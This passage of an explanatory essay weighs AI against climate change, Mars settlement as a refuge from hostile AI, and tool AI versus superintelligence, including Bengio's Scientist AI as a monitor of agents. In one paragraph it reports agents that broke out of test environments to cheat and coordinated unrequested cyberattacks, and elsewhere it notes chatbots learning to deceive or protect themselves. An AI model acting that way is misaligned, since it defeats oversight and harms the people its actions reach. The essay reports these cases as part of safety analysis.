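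The widest estimate comes from Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They added AI to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. In one version, AI raises growth about as much as computers and the internet did, and in the other, it starts a new industrial revolution. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the first version and 0.8°C in the second, for a total of 4.2°C.

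| Estimate | Savings (billion tonnes a year) | Additions | Net effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2035 | 1.4 | 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.05 lower | Wide adoption, no rebound |
| Stern and colleagues, 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 5 lower | Fast adoption in three sectors, no rebound |
| Ye and colleagues, modest growth, 2100 | about 8 | about 23 | 14 higher | Weak climate policy |
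| Ye and colleagues, industrial revolution, 2100 | about 12 | about 62 | 49 higher | Weak climate policy |

The last two rows describe a distant and pessimistic future. Even without AI, annual emissions in that scenario reach almost 62 billion tonnes, compared with about 35 billion from burning fuel in 2024. With weak policy, climate damage from AI cancels about a fifth to a quarter of its economic benefits, but with the best carbon tax in the model it cancels less than 4%. Whether AI helps or harms the climate therefore depends heavily on whether governments make pollution expensive, which they can do without AI.

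Technology companies often blur these distinctions when they advertise AI's benefits. The analyst Ketan Joshi examined their claims for a group of environmental organisations and judged 74% of them unproven, according to Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). He found no case where a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT had cut emissions substantially and verifiably. The organisations that commissioned him campaign against the industry, and unproven claims may still be true. But Joshi's distinction between types of AI is important, because companies cite the savings from older, specialised systems to defend the energy use of generative ones.

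### From a discovery to a power station

Efficiency alone won't get emissions to zero, so invention still has a large role. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero by 2050 must come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The IEA lowered that share to about 35% in 2023.

Fusion, the most ambitious example, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, and emits no carbon dioxide. Altman has invested in the fusion company Helion and backed its plan for a pilot plant in 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Hassabis told the Guardian that AI's benefits for the climate alone would "far outweigh the energy costs". *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) quotes this remark as an example of techno-optimist rhetoric.

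The early steps towards fusion power depend mostly on knowledge. Engineers have to hold a gas at over 100 million degrees, get more energy out than the whole plant uses, and find wall materials that survive years of neutron bombardment. In 2022 a US laboratory got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. AI can help at this stage. Google DeepMind has trained a system to control the hot gas in a Swiss reactor, and better simulations could rule out bad designs before anyone builds them. Testing a wall material still takes time, because engineers have to see how it ages.

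After that, a company has to finance and build a pilot plant, get a licence, find a site, connect to the grid and then repeat the process hundreds of times. AI companies, including some of the richest in the world, already struggle with some of these steps when they use ordinary power stations. They can't get enough electricity on time, even though the technology is well understood. Schmidt (2026) wrote in a commentary for Fortune that, of roughly 16 gigawatts of capacity expected in 2026, only about 5 gigawatts of power generation was under construction in March. The IEA reports slow grid connections and a shortage of gas turbines.

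Rough arithmetic shows how much the pace of construction matters. A tenth of the world's electricity in 2030 will be about 3,200 terawatt-hours, which would take around 400 fusion plants of one gigawatt each. If the first full-size plant opens in 2035 and the number of plants then doubles every two years, fusion would reach that output in about 2052. If AI solved the physics five years sooner, the date would move to 2047. If companies instead learned to double the number of plants every year, it would be about 2044, without any scientific speed-up.

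New materials go through a similar process. DeepMind's GNoME system predicted more than 2 million new crystal structures, some of which might improve batteries or solar panels. A chemist still has to make and test each promising one, turn it into a working cell and find a manufacturer that can produce it cheaply. For solar power, scientists did much of this work decades ago, and the remaining obstacles are often financial. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023. A better solar cell would do little for a country where borrowing costs make any solar farm too expensive.

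Optimists can reply that very advanced AI would speed up construction too. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes robots that build solar panels and more robot factories, with output growing by 30% a year or more. In that case my 2052 date would be far too late. But such growth requires the kind of AI that raises the greatest safety concerns, and an economy growing that fast would need a lot of energy before it had replaced fossil fuels. Governments would still have to decide where the plants could go and whether to close the coal stations.

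### Schmidt's case for betting on AI

When asked whether AI's energy needs were compatible with climate goals, Schmidt said the world would miss those goals regardless, "because we're not organized to do it", according to ITPro's *'We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway'*. He said AI's needs would far exceed any energy savings elsewhere, so he preferred to let the technology grow and hope that it solved the problem.

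The best version of this argument uses the IEA's numbers. Data centres cause about 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel, so even closing all of them would barely slow warming. If letting them grow adds 350 to 500 million tonnes of emissions a year and AI could cut 1.4 billion, growth lowers emissions on average when the chance of getting those cuts is above roughly 25% to 36%. A breakthrough in clean energy would strengthen the case.

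But AI's climate benefits and harms come mostly from different kinds of AI. The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus made this objection soon after Schmidt spoke. His *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich as saying that large language models "are not the AI we need to address climate change". Marcus also doubted that systems which failed at simple logic puzzles would help much. That doubt looks weaker now that AI models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Still, a programme that controls a building's heating doesn't need a frontier language model, so society could have most of the savings the IEA describes without most of the growth in data centres.

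Governments also don't have to make the choice Schmidt presents, because they could tax carbon and let AI companies build whatever remains profitable. Ye and colleagues found that in their model climate policy raises the best level of investment in AI, because a less damaged economy gives a better return on it. And missing a target isn't a reason to stop limiting warming, because 2.2°C does less harm than 2.5°C.

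Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. Schmidt has since proposed that data centres build their own power supplies, but his aim was to protect household electricity bills. In the United States, many developers building their own supplies are turning to natural gas. Schmidt has also admitted, in a passage quoted by Fortune, that "we don't know what AI will deliver". If AI doesn't help fix the climate, the extra carbon dioxide from powering it will still be in the air.

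### Why 80,000 Hours and Ord rank climate below AI

Climate change could still deserve priority over AI if it were the greater danger. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate change will cause floods, famines, fires and droughts, and that the poorest people will suffer most. It ranks climate change lower because it expects civilisation to survive. It interprets the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, to mean that the world will most likely warm by 2°C to 3°C. Even in the worst cases, at about 6°C, most of the Earth would remain habitable.

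80,000 Hours makes similar arguments about food and income. With 5°C of warming, maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%, but wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18%. Farmers have roughly tripled crop yields since 1961 despite the warming so far. For income, 80,000 Hours uses one of the most pessimistic estimates, a 30% loss of world output. If the economy would otherwise have grown sixfold in 75 years, people would still be 4.2 times as rich as they are today.

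Averages are a poor guide to who goes hungry, though. A good wheat harvest in Canada doesn't help a farmer in Malawi who has lost her maize and can't afford imports. 80,000 Hours also notes that average income is higher in 2100 than today in every IPCC scenario. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the growth figures in those scenarios are assumptions that leave out climate damage.

Toby Ord reached the same ranking in *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from unaligned AI. He looked at extreme heat, crop failure and a runaway greenhouse effect, and found no known way for warming to plausibly wipe out humanity. He kept a small probability because the climate could still change in ways we don't expect. His one in 1,000 doesn't include indirect risks, such as the possibility that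 climate change could make war between nuclear powers more likely.

Both accounts also depend on how much attention each problem already gets. 80,000 Hours counts about $1.6 trillion a year in climate finance, while only around 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI. This difference is a reason to put the next researcher or donation into AI safety, but it doesn't make climate change less harmful.

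### What climate researchers and AlgorithmWatch answer

Some climate researchers think people like Ord are too confident that civilisation would survive. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have paid too little attention to the worst cases. They wrote that about two billion people could live in extreme heat by 2070 if emissions are high and the population grows fast, compared with about 30 million today. They worry more about harvest failures, mass migration and wars happening together than about heat killing everyone. Nobody can put a reliable probability on such a chain of events, and the same is true of many steps in the argument for AI risk.

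Another concern is tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if warming stops. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that several become likely between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Even an irreversible loss might not be existential, because the ice would take centuries or longer to melt and people could move away from the coast, though at enormous cost. But tipping points are a strong argument against waiting for AI, because even a very capable system might have no practical way to restore an ice sheet.

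AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, objects to the method of comparison itself. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, but they argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal opinions, not based on repeated trials. If you multiply even a 1% guess by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now. They also ask what happens if AI-designed fusion comes too late, or if AI saves energy overall while its data centres use up a town's water.

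They add that risks with long causal chains get too little weight. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy, for example, and leave countries unable to cooperate against any existential threat. They concede that researchers would need to test whether such a bias exists. Finally, they complain that talk of distant catastrophe suits AI companies because it makes them look responsible without threatening their profits. That may be true of some companies, but it isn't evidence about whether the risk is real.

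The objection about future people matters less than it first appears, because on these figures AI is by far the greater danger even if we count only people alive today. With eight billion people, Ord's one in ten for AI would mean an average loss of up to 800 million lives, and his one in 1,000 for climate would mean 8 million. The World Health Organization also expects climate change to cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. If that rate lasted 75 years, it would add about 19 million deaths, bringing the climate total to 27 million.

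The gap almost disappears with other estimates of AI risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which gives an expected loss of about 30 million lives, close to the climate total. The climate figure also leaves out deaths from floods, wars and most diseases, so on this estimate climate could easily be worse. AlgorithmWatch is therefore right that much depends on subjective probabilities, although estimates of unlikely but extreme climate outcomes depend on expert judgment too.

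Loi and colleagues would reject this arithmetic in any case, because they think benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights. On that view, a company that worsens a drought in a poor country can't excuse itself by pointing to the lives its technology might one day save.

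## Would a settlement on Mars protect humanity from AI?

Elon Musk's case for Mars as insurance rests on "species-level redundancy", a phrase from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A settlement would serve as a backup for humanity, like a copy of important files kept in another building. But it would have to be able to survive without Earth, and it would not help if the same disaster could reach both planets.

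### Musk's bolt-hole and Hassabis's answer

Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and later showed him round SpaceX's rocket factory near Los Angeles. Accounts of their conversation in the canteen differ. According to a 2017 Vanity Fair profile, quoted in Financial Advisor, each man claimed to be working on the most important project in the world, Musk on settling other planets and Hassabis on building superintelligence. Musk said one reason to settle Mars was that people would need a refuge if AI turned on them. Hassabis, amused, replied that AI would follow them there.

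*The Control Key*, a Time article on Magzter, is probably closer to the source because it quotes Hassabis about the visit. In that version, Musk's reasons for going to Mars were world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation, with no mention of AI. In the New York Times account, as retold by Gizmodo Australia, it was also Hassabis who raised the problem. He said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow, and Musk had no answer. So it is unclear whether Musk already thought of Mars as a refuge from AI.

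He soon doubted this, saying in public in 2014 that Mars would not be a good escape route from hostile machines, according to Fortune (2014). The later Vanity Fair profile reported that he could still imagine cases in which AI would stay behind on Earth.

Hassabis's objection is hard to answer because AI is software. People need about six months to reach Mars, but a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes. A hostile superintelligence might target the settlement to get Mars's raw materials or to remove a possible rival, and it could take over the many computers and robots there. The settlers could cut the radio link, but only if they noticed the danger in time and could live without software updates from Earth.

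### Which disasters a second settlement covers

A simple formula separates the disasters that Mars would help with from the rest. Let c be the chance of a disaster that destroys both settlements, and e the chance of one that destroys civilisation on Earth alone, given that no shared disaster happens. Let m be the chance that the Mars settlement then fails too, perhaps because it still needed supplies. The chance of losing everything is

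c + (1 − c) × e × m.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone on both planets is 10%, and that if it doesn't happen, the risk of one that would kill everyone on Earth alone is 1%. Without a settlement, the total risk of extinction is 10.9%. A settlement with an even chance of surviving without Earth would lower it to 10.45%. Staying on Earth and using safety research to cut the shared risk from 10% to 9.5% would lower the total slightly more, to about 10.4%.

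| Illustrative values | No settlement | With settlement | No settlement, c cut to 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10%, e = 1%, m = 50% | 10.9% | 10.45% | 10.4% |
| Settlement more likely to fail (m = 90%) | 10.9% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Settlement sturdier (m = 20%) | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Earth in more danger (e = 5%) | 14.5% | 12.25% | 14.0% |

The result reverses easily. With the other values in the first row held fixed, Mars becomes the better choice if e is above about 1.1%, m is below 45%, or safety research can cut c by less than about 0.45 percentage points. The formula also leaves out cost, and removing half a percentage point of shared risk might be much cheaper or much more expensive than building a city on Mars.

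Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give a rough idea of e for the next hundred years. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about one in 1,000 each, and all natural disasters together at one in 10,000. That makes e about 0.3%, and a settlement with m at 50% would lower the total risk by only 0.14 percentage points. Asteroids add almost nothing to e, because Ord puts them at one in a million.

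Engineered pandemics matter far more. Ord puts the risk from them at one in 30, and if they belong in e, the settlement's benefit rises to about 1.6 percentage points. They may well belong there, because the six-month journey would act as a quarantine. Passengers who caught a fast-acting virus before leaving would fall ill on the way, though an attacker could still send the virus deliberately. The settlement might therefore survive a virus that terrorists designed with AI, but it probably wouldn't survive a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead.

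The settlement would also have to be self-sustaining before an AI catastrophe. In February 2026, Musk thought a Mars city would take more than 20 years. Wall's *Humanity could settle Mars by 2055, Elon Musk says* reported Musk's earlier forecast of 30 years for a self-sustaining one. Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030. On these forecasts, if superintelligence followed in 2035 and went wrong, no settlement on Mars could yet survive without Earth, even if the AI left Mars untouched.

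### What self-sufficiency would take

A settlement that still imported vital parts or medicine would survive the loss of Earth only until its stocks ran out. Suppose the chips that control its air supply last ten years and the settlers have one full set of spares. Once the ships stopped coming, the settlers would have 20 years to learn to make new chips.

Nobody knows how many people that would require. The engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 settlers could survive on Mars using local resources. He compared the hours of work needed for air, food, energy and tools with the hours the settlers would have. Larger groups do better in his model because many people can share one greenhouse or workshop. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining present-day technology takes at least 100 million people. The two figures aren't directly comparable,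 because Salotti's settlers live simply and don't make advanced chips. SpaceX's figure is a million people and millions of tonnes of cargo, according to Mexico Business News' *SpaceX Targets 2026 Launch for Heavy-Lift Reusable Starship*.

If Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, carries 100 people or 100 tonnes per trip, and the city needs only one million tonnes of cargo, building and populating it would take roughly 20,000 flights to Mars. The planets line up for the journey every 26 months, so a 20-year programme would have about nine launch windows, with about 2,200 ships leaving in each. If each ship needed ten tanker flights to refuel it in Earth orbit, SpaceX would have to launch about 30 Starships a day.

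By December 2026, SpaceX had launched 15 Starships. According to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026), US regulators were studying a limit of 100 launches a year for the first phase at the Texas site, and their review of a Florida pad covered up to 44. Musk wants several launches a day, so 30 a day is not absurd as a distant target.

Whether anyone tries to settle Mars could depend on launch costs alone. SpaceX's main rocket is the Falcon 9, and the company's filing puts the launch cost of the first one at about $2,700 per kilogram. At that price, lifting a million tonnes into Earth orbit would cost $2.7 trillion. SpaceX wants Starship to cut the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram by at least 99%, which would reduce the total to $185 billion or less. Refuelling flights, the cargo itself and the landing on Mars would cost extra.

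Even if rockets were cheap, medical questions would remain. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, were enthusiasts who became sceptics while researching *A City on Mars* (2023). Most of what doctors know about the body in space comes from healthy adults who spent months in orbit. Nobody has been pregnant or grown up in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. If settlers couldn't safely have children, the settlement would die out without new arrivals.

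Radiation is a more manageable problem. The Curiosity rover measured about 0.64 millisieverts a day on the surface, so an unprotected settler would pass NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in under three years. A few metres of soil overhead would block most of it, but settlers would have to live largely underground.

Engineers also have little experience of running a closed habitat for years. Starting in 1991, eight people tried to live for two years on what they grew and recycled in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona. Soil microbes used up so much oxygen that it fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and staff had to pump more in. A Chinese experiment in 2017 and 2018 went better, with its organisers reporting that they recycled about 98% of materials over 370 days, but its pumps and lamps came from factories outside the habitat.

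A NASA device called MOXIE extracted oxygen from the thin carbon dioxide atmosphere on Mars. It produced 122 grams in 16 runs, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. NASA built it as a small test. The result is evidence that the chemistry works, but a settlement would need large machines that run for decades.

The Weinersmiths recommend spending generations on research into reproduction, ecology and space law, and then sending a large group to Mars all at once. That would make a better backup than a rushed outpost, but it would come far too late to protect humanity from the AI now under development.

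Optimists expect robots to do much of the work, so the settlement would need fewer people. Relying on AI to run those robots makes the settlement easier to build but a worse refuge from AI. If the same family of models ran the air supply on Mars and the power grids on Earth, one hidden fault could make both fail.

### Shelters on Earth

After most disasters, Earth would still be a better place to live than Mars. The Weinersmiths point out that this would be true even after severe climate change and a nuclear war, because Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity. SpaceX's favourite example is the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but many small mammals survived it without the stored food and underground shelters that humans could have.

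Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at Oxford, examined purpose-built refuges in 2015 and doubted that they would add much protection. In most disasters, enough people would survive anyway on remote islands, in submarines or in isolated communities, and in the very worst ones a refuge might fail too. A refuge would therefore make a difference only in disasters between these extremes. The same reasoning limits how much protection a settlement on Mars could add.

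Islands are cheaper refuges from a pandemic than Mars. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island countries as possible refuges, with Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. During COVID, several Pacific islands kept the virus out for long periods by closing their borders. Survivors on an island could restart industry using Earth's mines, farms and libraries.

The formula can include such shelters. In the first illustrative case, if good shelters give survivors on Earth a 40% chance of rebuilding, the total risk falls from 10.9% to 10.54%. A Mars settlement is worth less once this cheaper protection is in place. If its survival is independent of whether those survivors rebuild, adding it lowers the risk by another 0.27 points, compared with 0.45 if there were no shelters.

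A settlement on Mars would protect people better than a bunker on Earth in a disaster that made the whole Earth uninhabitable, or in a war in which one side hunted down survivors. Neither would offer much safety from a superintelligence that was looking for people.

### Whether settlement would add new dangers

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. He starts from the claim that the most important space technology so far has been the long-range missile, which made nuclear war faster and harder to stop.

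Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. On Ord's figures, the chance that a natural impact will end civilisation this century is perhaps one in a million. If someone is more likely than that to use an asteroid as a weapon on the same scale, the technology does more harm than good. Settlers who mined and moved asteroids would have the skill to direct one at Earth.

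Deudney also expects settlements to weaken controls on dangerous technology. If governments on Earth agreed to ban the training of superintelligent AI, a laboratory on Mars would be much harder to inspect than one on Earth, and any AI built there could reach Earth by radio. In the formula, the settlement would lower m and raise c. But while Mars still imported its chips, governments could enforce the ban by stopping the shipments.

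Émile P. Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, made a related argument in a 2018 paper, *Space colonization and suffering risks*. Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would grow apart in culture, beliefs and eventually biology, and that no single government could keep the peace over such distances. Each world would fear a surprise attack and might strike first. Torres concluded that humanity should delay colonisation, perhaps for ever.

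The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in 2019 that this picture of war between worlds was unconvincing, and that the greater danger was people taking such arguments too seriously and never leaving Earth. His case is partly about the value of settling the wider universe, which depends on how much future lives count. Torres's argument also fits distant stars better than Mars, because a message to another star takes years, while Earth and Mars could negotiate within hours.

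A young settlement on Mars would have good reason to keep the peace, because a war with Earth would cut off its supplies. Once it could survive without Earth, it could serve as a backup, but it could also survive a war with Earth. People who want Mars as a backup therefore need an answer to Deudney's concern about war from that point on. Treaties, shared inspections and limits on moving asteroids might provide one, and they would be easier to agree on before anyone lives on Mars.

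### Musk's plans at the end of 2026

Musk's dates for Mars have slipped repeatedly. *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* (Kelvey) reports that in 2016 he proposed landing a capsule there by 2018, and that a year later he suggested Starship could land in 2022. By May 2025 he planned to send five uncrewed ships in 2026 and land people as soon as 2029. SpaceX's prospectus gives no date for a colony. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company is aiming for uncrewed cargo flights as early as 2028, and that traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of it sending people by 2030 below 20%.

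In February 2026, Musk shifted his focus to the Moon, which he had called "a distraction" a year earlier, according to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026). He now argues that SpaceX can learn faster there, because ships can leave every ten days and arrive two days later. In posts quoted in *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026), he also presented a lunar foothold as protection against a natural or man-made disaster on Earth. In July, according to Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026), he spoke of taking up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, a figure he admitted was outrageous.

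The Moon would be a worse refuge than Mars in most ways. It has almost no atmosphere and very little of the carbon and nitrogen that crops need, and Musk says that fuel is relatively scarce there. The trip takes only two days, so the Moon would also be a poor quarantine. The business case for the Moon is easier to see. A SpaceX investor told CNN that lunar operations would bring in revenue sooner, and Musk wants factories on the Moon to build AI satellites and launch them into deep space.

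Starship made progress during the year and first reached orbit in September. On its 15th flight, in November, it released 26 satellites and returned to Texas 22 and a half hours after take-off, where the launch tower caught it in mid-air. SpaceX lost the booster, which ran short of fuel on its way back. As of 1 December, neither the company nor the regulator had announced a date for the next flight, according to Tesla Mag. VietNamNet's *SpaceX sẽ làm gì tiếp theo sau kỳ tích Starship vừa lập?* (2026) lists life support, radiation, making fuel there and landing safely among the remaining problems for Mars.

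SpaceX's merger with xAI, which develops the Grok models, valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk told employees that data centres in space would "fund and enable" bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars, according to Fortune (2026). The AI business brought in around $10.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.1 billion from launches, Brumfiel reports in *SpaceX's giant rocket may leave NASA in the dust*.

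The same budget now pays for the Mars settlement and for frontier AI, one of the dangers the settlement is meant to survive. In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues cite Musk's bolt-hole remark and see a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI lead the debate about its risks. Musk has a clear conflict of this kind, because AI revenue is supposed to pay for his settlement.

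In the first illustrative example, Mars lowers the total risk by 0.45 points. That gain would disappear if xAI's work raised the shared risk by the same amount by making the race to superintelligence more dangerous. Musk could reply that other companies would build superintelligence anyway, and that a model designed to seek the truth, as SpaceX describes Grok, would be safer than theirs. If such a model lowered the shared risk by half a point, it would do more for human survival than the Mars settlement in the example.

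## Can the goals be reached without superintelligence?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, believes that tool AI could help cure diseases and repair the climate, and that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (quoted in Nextgov, *'Team Human' vs. AI*, 2024). If he is right, the grand goals conflict much less with safety, because people could have the benefits without the risks of AGI.

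### The case for tool AI

Tegmark made the argument in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He expects AI tools to improve medicine, cut road deaths through self-driving cars and speed up the development of clean energy, and he thinks AGI would add little to this for now. He would let companies sell any AI tool that met national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but keep AGI off the market until its developers could quantify its safety. He puts the meltdown risk of a nuclear reactor below one in a million per year, or about one in 10,000 over a century. Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI over a century is one in ten, a thousand times higher.

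Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. This makes his claim partly true by definition, because an AGI would count as a tool once people could control it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute day to day, gives a more useful test in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. He asks whether a system combines high intelligence, broad generality and the freedom to act by itself. For example, a bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but does only one thing, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is highly intelligent but narrow. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Tegmark uses the same three properties and counts self-driving cars as tools because they lack generality. Both men want to keep companies from building systems with all three.

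Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little without superintelligence. He argues that medicine already has biologists and chemists, so companies should give them better tools. He admits that cures for every disease would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He would also let companies join several limited systems into one that is highly general and capable, provided people could monitor how the parts work together. This makes the controls between the parts very important, because removing them could leave something close to the AGI he wants to prevent.

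On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Their *Statement on Superintelligence* has more than 71,000 signatures. Its preamble says only that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", which is weaker than Tegmark's claim that they could deliver nearly everything people want from AI.

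The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also published a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 64% figure is better evidence of opposition to a race, because people can reject unregulated development and still want their country to move fast.

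### AlphaFold as a bounded system

Supporters of tool AI cite AlphaFold more than any other example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on its surface. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, and on large collections of protein sequences. To predict a structure, AlphaFold compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If species with a different amino acid at position 12 usually have a different one at position 80 too, the amino acids at those positions probably touch when the protein folds, even though they are far apart on the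 chain. AlphaFold combines many clues like this into a complete shape and gives each part a confidence score. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was about the width of an atom. DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predicted structures.

The system mostly predicts one fixed shape for each protein, although many proteins move as they work. It often predicts almost the same shape for a healthy protein and a version with a harmful mutation. It does badly on proteins with no fixed shape, such as MYC, which helps drive many cancers and which chemists have tried to block for decades. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. It still can't predict whether blocking a protein will shrink a tumour or whether the drug will damage the liver.

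AlphaFold can be wrong, but it can only return a set of coordinates, and a scientist decides what to do with them. If a hospital asked a general autonomous system to find a treatment for pancreatic cancer, the system might read thousands of papers, write software, order chemicals and hire a laboratory. It would choose most of these steps itself, and it might also decide that it needed more computing power or that a safety check was slowing it down. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks and worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

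### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to build AI with general intelligence but no autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a Scientist AI. It would develop theories about the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but it would have no goals of its own. It could therefore know far more than AlphaFold and still only answer questions.

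Today's chatbots learn by imitating what people write, and then by earning approval for their answers. Bengio thinks this can teach them to flatter, deceive or protect themselves, as people do. A Scientist AI would learn from the same documents but treat most of them as evidence that somebody made a claim. If a company announces that its new drug works, the training data would record that the company said so, and the system would have to estimate separately the probability that the drug works.

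For example, suppose one in ten such drugs works, and companies announce success for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. For every 100 drugs, companies would make 9 true announcements and 27 false ones, so the system should give an announced drug a 25% chance of working. A chatbot that had read only the announcements might repeat that the drug works.

Scientists could use this to plan research. The AI would keep several theories that fit the data and suggest the experiment most likely to tell them apart. For example, testing whether a tumour shrinks could settle the choice between two theories if only one predicts that it will, but wouldn't help if both do. People would then run the experiment and add the result to the data.

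The Scientist AI could also check the actions of AI agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Scientist AI estimates the chance of various harms, and if the risk is too high, the surrounding software blocks the patch. *AI Safety* treats this as one layer of protection that still needs independent checks and controls on the rest of the system.

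An obvious worry is that a very capable predictor might develop goals anyway. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, respond with a rule for training: nothing may reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. They argue that causing a major disaster would take many coordinated false answers, and that training would have no reason to produce such a pattern. Their main result is

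chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous systems among all possible systems with a similar training error, and C is how many times training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. If C were a million, the limit would rise to one in 1,000. Nobody has measured either number, though Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think both are small. They have not yet provided a finished method for turning ordinary documents into the training data they need. The result also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest system, or agents that developers build on it.

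That last gap is serious because there is a simple way to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. According to the 2025 proposal, a developer could feed the AI's answers and new observations back into the next question.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* It received C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that one aim of the project is to speed up scientific research. The C$300 million is less than a thousandth of what Javorsky said companies would invest in building superintelligence that year.

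### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Governments can speed up some technologies while slowing others. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, an approach he called differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that the danger of an invention can depend on what already exists. For example, a long-range missile is less dangerous if other countries have already built a shield that can stop it.

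Suppose a technology that makes it easier to start a pandemic arrives in 2030, and a reliable defence arrives in 2040. If the chance of a disaster is 1% in each year between, the total risk is about 9.6%. Developing the defence by 2035 would cut it to 4.9%, and also delaying the dangerous technology by three years would cut it to 2%.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) argues that governments already follow this principle in energy when they favour low-emission technology. Countries such as Germany subsidised solar power when it was expensive, without having to halt energy research. The subsidies helped manufacturers expand, and the price of panels then fell by about 90% during the 2010s.

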